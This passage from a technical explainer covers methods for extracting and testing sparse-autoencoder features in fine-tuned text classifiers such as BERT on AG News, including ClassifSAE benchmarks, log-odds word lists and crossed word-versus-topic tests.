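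TopK replaces the SAE's penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active features directly, and no penalty shrinks the activations that remain. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents the L1 loss but uses TopK in practice. TopK's weakness is that every input gets the same number of features. With $k = 8$, a comma gets as many features as "Phelps". A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest $k \times B$ activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.

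*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) trained several kinds of SAE on the same CLIP embeddings, aiming for about 380 active features out of 16,384. These are image embeddings, so the numbers may not carry over to BERT. The paper also tried to predict each image's class, out of 1,000, from the features active on it. It did this without training a separate classifier, using only statistics on how much more often each feature is active on a class than overall.

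| SAE | Active features per image | Variance explained | Features active on at least one validation image | Classes guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 346 | 89.9% | 67.1% | 76.0% |
| TopK | 380 | 97.0% | 45.5% | 61.1% |
| BatchTopK | 381 | 97.3% | 71.3% | 0.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 383 | 98.6% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

L1 was the worst at reconstruction and the best at guessing classes. Stępień and colleagues take this as a sign that the two goals compete at some point. But BatchTopK's guesses were close to chance, even though its features explain 97.3% of the variance and can hardly lack information about the classes. More likely, the guessing rule suits some SAEs much better than others. Either way, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that are easy to match to classes.

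### Dead features

A TopK feature learns only from inputs on which its activation is among the $k$ largest. If no input meets this condition any longer, the feature stops learning and will probably never be active again. Researchers call such a feature dead. In the comparison above, about 8,900 of the 16,384 TopK features were not active on any validation image.

The usual remedy is an extra loss term that trains the dead features to reconstruct the residual $h - \hat{h}$, the part of $h$ that the live features fail to reconstruct. This gives the dead features a training signal without disturbing the live ones. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea when they train an SAE first on general text and then on the task's own texts, where features that were useful before may never be active. Training those features on the residual makes them available for concepts specific to the task.

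Dead features distort sparsity statistics. If half of the 6,144 features in the BERT example were dead, the live half would activate on an average of 0.26% of tokens instead of 0.13%. Reports of an average should therefore include the number of live features. Many dead features may also mean that the SAE is too wide for its data.

### Width, k and data for a BERT classifier

Two published configurations for BERT-base on AG News differ in nearly every respect. Kerrigan and colleagues built one for browsing features in a visual tool. The other comes from *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues), which introduced the ClassifSAE method.

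| | Kerrigan and colleagues | Le Bail and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 768 | 768 |
| Features | 6,144 (8 × 768) | 1,536 (2 × 768) |
| $k$ | 8 | 10 |
| Hidden states used | Every token | [CLS] only |
| Average activation rate | 0.13% of tokens | 0.65% of texts |
| Hidden states available in the AG News training set | About 5.3 million | 120,000 |

A wider SAE needs more training data. If the wider SAE were trained on [CLS] states alone, each feature would be active on only 120,000 × 8 / 6,144 ≈ 156 training texts on average. With so few texts, it may well learn features that describe individual news stories. Training on every token raises the average to about 6,900 tokens per feature. With the narrower SAE and $k = 10$, the average feature is active on about 780 texts.

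Storing the states is manageable. At four bytes per number, 5.3 million hidden states take about 16 GB. An SAE reads them in batches, so it avoids the memory problem of hierarchical clustering. Poché and colleagues say small training runs take minutes on a consumer graphics card, though large SAEs can take hours.

Features can be extracted from word tokens or from the [CLS] token, which Poché and colleagues recommend for classification. Features on [CLS] describe the whole text, so finding out which words activate them takes a further method. Features on word tokens can be matched directly to the words they are active on. For instance, Kerrigan and colleagues found one that is active on mentions of the Nintendo Wii and DS, and another on discussions of hostages. However, word-token features at layer 12 can't affect the prediction.

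Using word tokens also requires a rule for deciding when a whole text activates a feature. Kerrigan and colleagues count a feature as active in a text if it activates on at least one token, and use its highest activation as the text's value. Under this rule, a 44-token text with eight active features per token can activate up to 352 features, and a longer text can activate more. A [CLS]-only SAE with $k = 10$ always gives ten, so feature counts from the two designs are not comparable. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, test such pooling rules alongside the SAE's width. Their classifiers built on SAE features from large language models reached a macro F1 (an accuracy score averaged over classes) above 0.8, better than classifiers using the raw hidden states.

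**Padding.** Software that processes texts in batches adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If it pads every AG News item to 128 tokens, about two thirds of the hidden states belong to padding. The SAE then uses some of its features to reconstruct these states, and the activation rates per token become meaningless. Under the rule that one active token makes a feature active on a text, a padding feature will count as active on every short text. It will even look class-specific if one class has shorter texts than the others. Kerrigan and colleagues list ignoring padding tokens as a possible improvement to their own analysis. The attention mask marks the real tokens, so applying it both when collecting the states and when counting activations fixes the problem.

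Le Bail and colleagues say that their method needs between 10,000 and 100,000 texts. They train every SAE on 10 million hidden states, which means about 83 passes over AG News and over 800 passes over their smallest dataset, which has 12,000 tweets. They observed that some features of the plain SAE become active on a large share of the texts, a problem they blame on this repetition.

Adding general text, as Wu and colleagues do, would avoid the repetitions. But general text shows less of what fine-tuning changed in BERT, so the SAE would learn many directions that are unchanged from the base model. Training on general text and then on task text is a reasonable compromise if the task has few examples, but AG News is large enough not to need it.

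Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can help show whether fine-tuning created a feature. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* used SAEs on both models to find the shift towards task words, which on a dataset from Spotify included "rock", "happy" and "sad". If each model has its own SAE, feature 1,200 in one doesn't correspond to feature 1,200 in the other, and some differences will come from the SAEs' random starting weights. It's safer to run the same SAE on both models as well, and see whether a given feature is active on the same texts.

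### SAEs on small classifiers

Most research on SAEs concerns large generative models, and it isn't obvious that the method works as well on a small model with a narrow task. The pilot study by Kerrigan and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They gave five PhD students, all working on interpretability or explainability, half an hour with the AG News SAE. Some doubted its quality because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce the activations with their own test sentences. One said the tool was nice but "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

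Security classifiers are typically smaller than the models to which researchers usually apply SAEs. In *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) applied techniques developed for large foundation models to classifiers fine-tuned to detect hate speech and deepfakes. The SAEs produced meaningful explanations in both cases. But Breuer and colleagues also identified challenges that they consider critical, and they conclude that SAEs will only be useful in security once these are solved. Together, the two studies support using SAEs on small classifiers to generate hypotheses, but not trusting a feature's label without further tests.

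### Using the classifier's predictions during extraction

None of the methods above uses the classifier's predictions. The training loss of a plain SAE rewards reconstructing a text's length as much as its topic if both account for the same amount of variance. Someone who wants twenty features that explain the predictions may find that most of a plain SAE's features are unrelated to them. Several methods therefore use the predictions in training.

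ConceptSHAP (Yeh et al., 2020) is a method for finding directions that are sufficient for the classifier's decisions. In the version that Le Bail and colleagues tested, a concept is active when its dot product with the hidden state exceeds a threshold. A small network rebuilds the hidden state from the active concepts, and training rewards concepts that let the rest of the model make its usual predictions. Two other terms in the training objective pull each concept towards the hidden states closest to it and push different concepts apart.

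HI-Concept, by Zhao and colleagues (2024), adds a reward for concepts that influence the classifier's predictions. During training, it switches off random subsets of the concepts, measures how much the predictions change, and adjusts the concepts to make the change larger. It also has a loss term for reconstructing the hidden state.

ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept must repeatedly run the classifier's later layers. ClassifSAE avoids this by using only stored hidden states and predicted labels. On AG News with BERT, it took 2 minutes 34 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 9 minutes 10 seconds for ConceptSHAP and 10 minutes 56 seconds for HI-Concept. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, ClassifSAE took 14 minutes and HI-Concept took 84.

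### ClassifSAE step by step

The method first runs the classifier on all training texts. For each text $i$, it stores the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ and the hidden state $h_i$ of one token, which for BERT is [CLS]. It uses the predicted label even when the prediction is wrong, because the aim is to explain the classifier.

A TopK SAE then encodes each hidden state into activations $z$. ClassifSAE sets aside a small part of them, $z_{\text{class}}$, and trains a linear classifier $g$ to predict $\hat{y}_i$ from that part alone. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

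$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = \text{CE}\big(g(z_{\text{class}}),\ \hat{y}\big)$$

Because $g$ and the SAE train together, $g$'s prediction errors also update the encoder. Features useful for the prediction move into $z_{\text{class}}$, and the remaining features can reconstruct everything else.

This alone would allow the SAE to reserve one feature for each class, which would tell the researcher nothing new. The activation-rate penalty works against that. In a batch of $B$ texts, it looks up for each feature $j$ the $T = \gamma B$ texts on which the feature is most active, called $\mathcal{I}_j$. Activations on those texts are free, and all others cost:

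$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{I}_j} |z_{ij}|$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a batch size of 500, a feature can be active on 50 texts without penalty. A batch from AG News has about 125 Sports texts, so a feature active at strength 1 on all of them would be penalized for 75, while a feature for Olympic swimming would not be penalized. Unlike TopK, which limits the number of features per text, this penalty limits how many texts each feature can be active on.

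The effect of $\gamma$ depends on the number of classes. A feature active on at most 10% of the texts can't cover a class that makes up 25% of them, so covering Sports takes at least three such features. In a balanced dataset with two classes, covering either class takes at least five. The penalty therefore favors features for subtopics, whether or not the classifier uses those subtopics.

The combined loss is

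$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TopK}} + 1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TopK}}$ is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the batch mean, plus the term for dead features. An SAE that did no better than the mean would add only 0.01 to the total loss, while a classifier $g$ that assigned equal probability to four classes would add ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Training therefore shapes the features in $z_{\text{class}}$ far more to predict labels than to reconstruct hidden states.

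After training, the researcher keeps only $z_{\text{class}}$, drops any feature that is almost never active, and assigns each remaining feature to the class on which its average activation is highest. For GPT-J, a language model fine-tuned on AG News, the features include some that are more specific than the dataset's four classes, such as those GPT-4 labelled "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam".

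Le Bail and colleagues also use such features to explain an error. A version of Pythia-1B classified a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as World. Two of the three features active on the report were associated with Sports. The third was associated with World, and an attribution method traced its activation to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this feature led to the mistake. That is plausible, but the attribution only shows which words activated the feature. Showing that the feature caused the error would require switching it off and checking whether the prediction changes to Sports.

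### The benchmark

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with ICA, ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and a plain TopK SAE, extracting 20 concepts with each. For the plain SAE, they used a logistic regression to pick the 20 features afterwards. The four datasets were AG News, IMDB film reviews, and two sets of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and one for sentiment. The seven models ranged from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned five and adapted the other two, Llama and Mistral, with a trained prompt. For BERT, they applied all methods to the hidden state that feeds the classification head.

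Their measure of whether a feature has one meaning is new. ConceptSim takes the texts on which feature $j$ is active, turns each into a vector $e$ with a separate sentence-embedding model, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{ConceptSim}(j) = \frac{1}{\binom{N_j}{2}} \sum_{i < i'} \cos\big(e(s_i),\, e(s_{i'})\big)$$

$N_j$ is the number of texts that activate feature $j$. If three texts activate a feature and their pairwise similarities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is the average, 0.4. The method decides which texts count as active by splitting the activations into a high and a low group in the way that minimises the variance within the groups. The score for a whole method weights each feature by its number of pairs. A feature active on 100 texts has 4,950 pairs and one active on 10 texts has 45, so rare features have little effect on the score. The standardised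 version subtracts the average similarity of all pairs of texts in the dataset and divides by the standard deviation, to make datasets comparable.

These BERT results are averaged over the four datasets. The label-flip rate here covers only texts on which the ablated feature is active. Recovery accuracy is the share of texts whose predicted class stays the same when the reconstruction from the 20 concepts replaces the hidden state.

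| Method | Label-flip rate | Activation rate (texts) | Recovery accuracy | ConceptSim, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.48% | 100% | 99.52% | 0.014 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.63% | 37.6% | 96.50% | 0.246 |
| HI-Concept | 29.66% | 39.2% | 99.33% | 0.180 |
| TopK SAE | 2.04% | 20.4% | 97.39% | 0.314 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.86% | 9.5% | 97.75% | 0.451 |

The recovery accuracies are all high, but the test is easy at this point in the network. With four classes, the prediction depends on just three differences between scores, and the head computes these almost linearly from the [CLS] state. Any 20 directions that preserve those three dimensions well enough will give high accuracy. ICA has the highest recovery accuracy, but its features have almost no common meaning.

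ClassifSAE's ConceptSim score of 0.451 means that two texts sharing a feature are 0.45 standard deviations more similar than two random texts. This is the best result in the table, but it is weak evidence that each feature has a single clear meaning.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. HI-Concept's label-flip rate for BERT was 53.03% on AG News but 1.66% on offensive tweets, where ClassifSAE reached 10.34%. In Le Bail and colleagues' results, the plain SAE had a higher ConceptSim than ClassifSAE on IMDB with BERT (0.3096 against 0.3045 before standardisation), although they write that ClassifSAE scores higher for every pair of model and task. On AG News, ClassifSAE scored clearly higher, at 0.1566 against 0.1297.

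The ranking also changes with the model. For BERT, HI-Concept seems to find the most influential features on three of the four datasets, and ClassifSAE the most coherent ones, also on three. For Llama, ClassifSAE had the highest average label-flip rate (17.56%), followed by the plain SAE (16.03%), and HI-Concept dropped to 7.30%. All results come from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

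The plain SAE allows ten of its 1,536 features to be active on each text, so the average feature is active on 0.65% of texts. On AG News, however, the 20 features that the logistic regression selected were active on an average of 24.2% of texts. If that average includes all 20, they make up nearly five of the ten active features on a typical text. The features that best predict the class are therefore broad, and an SAE's low average activation rate is a poor guide to how often the features someone examines will be active.

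### Why influence and coherence conflict

No method in the table leads on both influence and coherence, partly because the label-flip rate can miss evidence that is split across several features. For the Phelps item, Sports was ahead of World by 3.8. Suppose one broad sports feature contributes 4.0 to the score for Sports. Removing it puts World ahead by 0.2 and flips the prediction. If two narrower features, one for swimming and one for Olympic medals, contribute 2.0 each instead, removing either one leaves Sports ahead by 1.8. Neither flips the label on its own, although together they provide the same evidence as the broad feature.

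The narrow features would score better on ConceptSim, because texts about swimming are more alike than texts about sport in general. Training for large effects will favour broad features that hold all the evidence for a class, while training for low activation rates will split that evidence across narrower features. Counting only the texts on which a feature is active stops the measure from penalising rare features, but not from penalising evidence shared between features.

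Results from Le Bail and colleagues fit this account. On Pythia-1B with AG News, they removed growing shares of the features assigned to one class, starting with the most active. Accuracy fell steadily with ClassifSAE. With the plain SAE it fell less at first, but the damage was the same once all of the class's features were gone. The plain SAE's features were evidently redundant, each dispensable as long as the others remained. This is probably why its label-flip rate for BERT is only 2.04%.

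Training ClassifSAE with one component missing showed that the joint classifier accounted for most of the gain in influence, and the activation-rate penalty for most of the gain in coherence. The version with only the penalty had the highest ConceptSim. The full method is therefore a compromise between influence and coherence. To learn what a classifier depends on, it is better to give more weight to influence and to remove features in groups. Coherence matters more for describing the subtopics within a class.

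### What supervised extraction builds in

Several results of supervised methods partly reflect how the methods were trained. ClassifSAE's training penalizes activation rates above 10% ($\gamma = 0.1$), and its average rates for the seven models lie between 8.1% and 10.1%. This shows that the penalty works, but not that concepts in a fine-tuned classifier naturally occur in about a tenth of the texts. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the same hidden states would probably have given a higher rate.

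The same applies to class alignment. If the training objective is to predict the class from 20 features, most of those features will favour one class, so finding that they do is weak evidence of how BERT organises its hidden states. As Le Bail and colleagues note, HI-Concept's training maximises a proxy for label-flip rate, which similarly explains its lead on that measure. ClassifSAE doesn't train on label flips, but $g$ is linear and BERT's head is nearly linear, so a feature that helps $g$ probably lies along a direction that the head uses. Part of ClassifSAE's advantage over the plain SAE therefore also results from how it is trained.

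Shuffling the labels is one way to test how much of a result comes from the method itself. Stępień and colleagues did this for ClasSAE, a separate method despite its similar name, which trains an SAE together with a table that records which classes each feature serves. They compared this table with one computed independently from held-out images. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.822 with the true labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Classification accuracy fell from 75.0% to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Evidently, the method doesn't produce class features that hold up on new data when the labels are shuffled.

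This rules out the worst case, but supervised training may still have arranged the features into their current form. Because the shuffled labels have no connection with the hidden states, the control shows only that the states contain information about the true classes, which was already clear from the classifier's 93% accuracy. Supervision does change the features. With true labels, the share of variance explained was 93.4% and every feature was active on at least one image. With shuffled labels, the share of variance explained was 97.7% and only 52.2% of features were active on any image.

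A harder control would use labels that are real but irrelevant, such as whether a news item is longer than average. If ClassifSAE finds equally clean features for length, its clean features for Sports are not evidence that the classifier's representations are organised around sport. One could also run ClassifSAE on the base model's hidden states, using the fine-tuned model's predictions as labels. If a feature is equally clean there, fine-tuning did not create it.

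The plain SAE remains useful for the same reason. Its training uses no labels, so if one of its features is active almost only on Sports texts, the extraction method didn't create that selectivity. In the image experiments, the L1 SAE was slightly better at predicting classes than the standard version of ClasSAE (76.0% against 75.0%), even though it was trained without labels. For a claim about how a classifier represents its classes, a feature from an unsupervised method is better evidence than an equally selective one from ClassifSAE. ClassifSAE is more useful for quickly getting a short list of candidates, provided that later tests measure something its training didn't already reward.

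## Testing whether a feature follows domain words, general words or the topic of the document

A candidate feature may be active mostly on Sports texts for several reasons. It may follow words that belong to sports reporting, such as "medal". It may follow an ordinary word that sports reporters use slightly more often than other writers. Or it may follow the topic, and be active even on "the" and "after" when the text is about sport. Telling these apart requires a list of domain words, a list of general words, and texts in which the words and the topic don't match.

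### Word lists from the texts alone

The lists of domain words and general words should both come from the labelled texts, without any use of the model. If someone chooses the sports words by reading a feature's most active tokens, a test of whether the feature is active on sports words is almost certain to come out positive.

Simple statistics are poor at listing the words that distinguish two groups of texts. *Fightin’ Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared the words that Democratic and Republican senators used in speeches about abortion. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put "to" and "the" near the top, because very common words have the largest chance differences. Ranking by odds ratio instead filled the list with rare words such as "bankruptcy". The usual fixes don't help much. A stop list removes "her", which is a political word in that debate, and a minimum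 frequency promotes whatever words lie just above the minimum.

Their solution adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sides, in proportion to how common the word is overall, and then divides the difference by its uncertainty. Let $y^S_w$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in Sports, out of $n^S$ words, and let $y^O_w$ and $n^O$ be the same counts for the other classes. The prior adds $\alpha_0$ words to each side, of which $\alpha_w$ are $w$:

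$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{y^S_w + \alpha_w}{n^S + \alpha_0 - y^S_w - \alpha_w} - \ln\frac{y^O_w + \alpha_w}{n^O + \alpha_0 - y^O_w - \alpha_w}$$

$$z_w \approx \delta_w \Big/ \sqrt{\frac{1}{y^S_w + \alpha_w} + \frac{1}{y^O_w + \alpha_w}}$$

In an example with invented counts, Sports has 100,000 words, the other three classes have 300,000 in total, and $\alpha_0$ = 100,000. "Medal" occurs 90 times in Sports and 10 times elsewhere. It accounts for 100 of the 400,000 words, so $\alpha_w$ = 25. The two fractions are 115/199,885 and 35/399,965, and the logarithm of their ratio is $\delta$ = 1.88. The standard error is √(1/115 + 1/35) = 0.19, which gives $z$ = 9.8.

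"The" occurs 5,200 times in Sports and 15,000 times elsewhere, so $\alpha_w$ = 5,050. The fractions are 10,250/189,750 and 20,050/379,950, $\delta$ is 0.023, the standard error is 0.012, and $z$ is 1.9, just below the usual cut-off of 1.96. Without the prior, $z$ would be 2.6, and "the" would count as a sports word. In the Senate speeches, the prior likewise replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the top twenty Republican words with words like "infant" and "brutal".

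Two other statistics are common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\ln\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$, which compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Class-based TF-IDF comes from Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, who developed it to describe clusters of documents. It multiplies a word's count in the class by $\ln(1 + A/f_w)$, where $A$ is the average number of words per class and $f_w$ is the word's count in all classes together. On the invented counts, with a misspelling that occurs once added for comparison, the statistics give:

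| Word | In Sports | Elsewhere | Log-odds $z$ | PMI | Normalised PMI | Class-based TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medal | 90 | 10 | 9.8 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 622 |
| the | 5,200 | 15,000 | 1.9 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 9,274 |
| a misspelling | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 12 |

PMI ranks the misspelling above "medal". The normalised version divides by $-\ln p(w,c)$, which keeps the values between −1 and 1 and here ranks "medal" above the misspelling. Class-based TF-IDF gives "the" fifteen times the score of "medal". Grootendorst removed stop words from two of the three main datasets beforehand, and with stop words removed the statistic is good for naming a class. However, it can't be used to identify general words, so the log-odds are better for building the lists.

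The cut-off needs care because $z$ grows with the amount of text. The Sports part of the AG News training set has about 1.3 million tokens, 13 times as many as in the example. With a prior scaled up to match, "the" would reach a $z$ of about 7. A domain word should therefore also have a minimum $\delta$, such as 1, which means its odds in Sports are at least 2.7 times its odds elsewhere.

A word should count as general only if the whole interval $\delta$ ± 1.96 standard errors lies between, say, −0.2 and 0.2 in each of the four classes. Failing this test is not enough, because the misspelling also fails it, but only because one occurrence is too few to estimate its rate. "The" passes the stricter rule for Sports, with an interval from 0 to 0.05. The misspelling has an interval from −2 to 6.6, so it goes on neither list. Monroe and colleagues also offer a Laplace prior, which takes much more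 computation but sets most of the differences to exactly zero. When they applied it to senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, hardly any partisan words remained, as one would hope.

### Subwords, names and ambiguous words

A piece of a rare word, such as "er", has no class of its own. The simplest method is to count whole words, give each piece the class of its word, and use the highest activation among the pieces as the word's activation.

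Names should go on a separate list, including those of news agencies such as AFP. Names of athletes and teams have very high $z$ values in Sports, but a feature that follows people's names in every class will look like a sports feature if sports reports contain the most names. Names also make a word list specific to the events of one period.

Any word from a single story that many items repeat also gets a high $z$. Democrats did use "bankruptcy" more in the abortion debate, because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from avoiding fines through bankruptcy. Monroe and colleagues only argue that it is not among the words that matter most. Counting the texts that contain a word, instead of its occurrences, reduces the influence of texts that repeat it. A stricter check is to split the data by date and require a high $z$ in both parts.

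The statistics depend only on spelling, so "beat", "goal" and "gold" each get one value for all their senses. Leaving these words out makes the domain list cleaner, but they are worth keeping separately because they occur naturally in several classes and can be used to test whether a feature distinguishes senses.

### How a feature's activation divides between the lists

One can add up a feature's activation on each word list over all the texts, then divide each list's share of the total activation by its share of the tokens. Without this division, general words can have the larger total just because they are so common. Suppose that sports words make up 4.5% of all tokens and general words 60%, and that a feature has 27% of its total activation on sports words and 45% on general words. The ratios are 27/4.5 = 6 for sports words and 45/60 = 0.75 for general words, so the feature's average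 activation is eight times as high on sports words as on general words.

This correction doesn't rule out a topic feature. A feature that is equally active on every token of every Sports text, and nowhere else, has 12% of its activation on sports words. Its ratio is 12/4.5 = 2.7, although it doesn't distinguish between words. Computing the ratio within Sports texts fixes this, since the feature's ratio is then 12/12 = 1.

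A high activation threshold can also make a topic feature look like a word feature. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topic models from SAE features, counts a feature as active on a token only if its activation is above the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations. This is sensible for counting because the threshold adapts to each feature's usual range. But if a topic feature is slightly stronger on "medal" than on "the", a high threshold may leave only "medal". For this test, averaging all the activations, including zeros, is safer.

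Another test, which needs no word lists, measures the share of a feature's activation that falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, computed this share for every layer of Gemma-3-4B, a generative language model, and found that it was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. A high share is good evidence that a feature follows words. A low share is harder to interpret, because a feature that follows athletes' surnames would spread its activation over thousands of tokens and still follow words.

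### The crossed test

The most informative comparison measures both kinds of words in both kinds of texts. The following values are invented as an illustration. Each is a feature's mean activation on domain or general words, in Sports texts ("in") or in texts of other classes ("off"):

| Feature | Domain, in | Domain, off | General, in | General, off | Word effect | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
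| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −1.35 | 0.05 |

The word effect is the average difference in activation between domain and general words. For A, it is ((2.0 − 0.1) + (1.8 − 0.0))/2 = 1.85. The text effect is the average difference in activation between Sports and other texts, which for A is ((2.0 − 1.8) + (0.1 − 0.0))/2 = 0.15. A follows sports words wherever they occur, B follows the topic, and D follows general words. Someone who looked only at the most active tokens in Sports texts would find "medal" for both A and B and give them the same name.

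Feature C is active on sports words only when the text is about sport. From the two effects alone, it looks like a mixture of A and B, so the interaction is needed as well. In Sports texts, C's activation is 1.9 higher on domain words than on general words. In other texts the difference is 0.2, so the interaction is 1.7. The interaction is only 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. A feature for "beat" in the sense of winning a match would have the same pattern as C.

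The cell for domain words in other classes causes most of the trouble. Sports words are by definition rare there, and those that occur often have another meaning. If "gold" in the Business texts is always the metal, low activation may reflect the sense of the word and not the topic of the text. A Business story about a football club's debts would suit this cell, because "striker" and "league" keep their usual meaning. Both domain cells should contain the same words, each weighted equally. Otherwise the comparison is partly between different words, such as "medal" in Sports and "beat" in Business. Tokens from one text are not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole texts.

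For BERT, it makes sense to run the test below the last layer, because word tokens there can't affect the prediction.

### Neighbouring words or the whole text

A large text effect does not prove that a feature follows the topic of the whole text. The feature could be active on general words only because they are near sports words. In "the gold medal", for example, attention can copy information from "medal" into the hidden state of "the".

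In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used a control to separate the effect of nearby text from that of the wider document. In two generative models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, they compared natural documents with sequences of intact, unrelated sentences from different documents. After a feature becomes active, later hidden states stay aligned with its direction for a while. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents, so it depends partly on the document and not just on the sentence.

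They then trained SAEs that learn how long each feature should last. A feature's state is a running average of its activations:

$$s_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.9, the state falls by half in about 7 tokens. With 0.99, it takes 69, which is longer than an average AG News item. Most features were short-lived. The slowest 1% predicted the current subject almost as well as features that Luo and colleagues had selected using subject labels. If BERT is similar, only a small minority of an SAE's token-level features will follow the topic.

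The running average goes from left to right, which doesn't suit BERT, but the shuffling idea is easy to apply to it. One can insert the same neutral sentence, such as "Officials gave no further details", into Sports and Business items and measure the feature only on that sentence's tokens. The words are identical, so any difference must come from the surrounding text. Moving the sentence further from the nearest sports word shows whether the effect is local.

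The crossed test doesn't apply to features on the [CLS] token, because they don't have a separate value for each word. It also doesn't apply to the SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which have a single activation for each text of 128 tokens. The language model that describes these features is prompted to name a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and not to look for a trigger token. The description would therefore name a topic even if one word were driving the feature. Testing whether one word drives a whole-text feature requires changing the words in the text.

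### Changing the words and keeping the topic

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. For the sports feature, that means changing the vocabulary while keeping the subject, or the reverse. These are the expected activations for features A and B from the crossed test:

| Text | Sports words | About sport | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won the gold medal in the medley. | Yes | Yes | High | High |
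| She reached the wall before the other seven in the water. | No | Yes | Low | High |
| The auction house sold the gold medal for $80,000. | Yes | No | High | Low |

If the classifier no longer labels the second text as Sports, B's activation may be low because the model failed to recognise the topic. It's best to record the predicted class of each rewritten text and report these cases separately.

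BERT's mask token is a poor way to remove a word in this test, because BERT learned to predict masked words from their context. If "medal" is masked in "She won the gold medal", the hidden state at that position may well still encode "medal", and a word feature could remain active there. Substituting a different word avoids this problem.

The opposite test is to take the words that activate a feature most strongly and insert them into unrelated text. Ma and colleagues did this for supposed "reasoning features" in six generative models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 SAE features whose activations differed most between texts with step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into the web text. They measured the change in activation with Cohen's $d$, the difference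 between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation.

Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active with a $d$ of at least 0.2, a threshold that includes small effects. For the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect ($d$ of 0.8 or more). Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and kept the strongest result for each feature, which raises these percentages.

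Cohen's $d$ can also exaggerate the effect for sparse features. If a feature is zero on all the original texts and averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 after the insertion, the pooled standard deviation is 0.07 and $d$ is 1.4. This is a very large effect by the usual convention, but if the feature averages 2.0 on Sports texts, an activation of 0.1 is only 5% of that average. For a news classifier, it would be better to report the activation as a share of the in-class average and to insert an equal number of general words into other copies of the texts as a control.

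Ma and colleagues put the remaining 248 features through a harder test. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model, to propose what each feature might detect and then write counterexamples in up to ten rounds. Some were texts without reasoning, meant to activate the feature to more than half of its maximum. Others were paraphrases of reasoning texts, meant to bring its activation below 5% of the maximum. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

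The search could stop after three successful counterexamples of each kind, though, so a feature that followed reasoning in 95% of texts might also fail if the language model searched for the other 5%. "Reasoning" is also much vaguer than "sport". The procedure is still useful for topic features if one writes a fixed number of paraphrases and insertions in advance and reports how many changed the activation.

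### The evidence from fine-tuned BERT

In the study closest to this question, *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli fine-tuned BERT-base separately on three datasets of about 25,000 texts each: IMDb film reviews, Spotify app reviews rated from 1 to 5, and news headlines in five classes (wellness, food, politics, entertainment and sports). Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 54% to 93% on IMDb, from 12% to 57% on Spotify, and from 12% to 93% on the news headlines.

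Nadipalli then trained SAEs with 1,024 features and an L1 penalty on layers 3, 6 and 12 of the base and fine-tuned models. To interpret the features, he chose the three whose activations varied most across each dataset and plotted their activations on each token of a few hand-picked sentences.

At layer 3, the features of the base model were active mainly on general words such as prepositions and articles. After fine-tuning on IMDb, they were active on domain words such as "cast", "plot" and "director". In the news model, most tokens in the headline "10 Of The Best Yoga Poses For Sleep" had activations at this layer, with the highest values on "poses" and "sleep".

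The results for layer 6 are less clear. According to the paper's summary, the news features were active on domain words and general meaning, but in the example headline they were active mostly on punctuation and the tokens that mark the start and end of the text.

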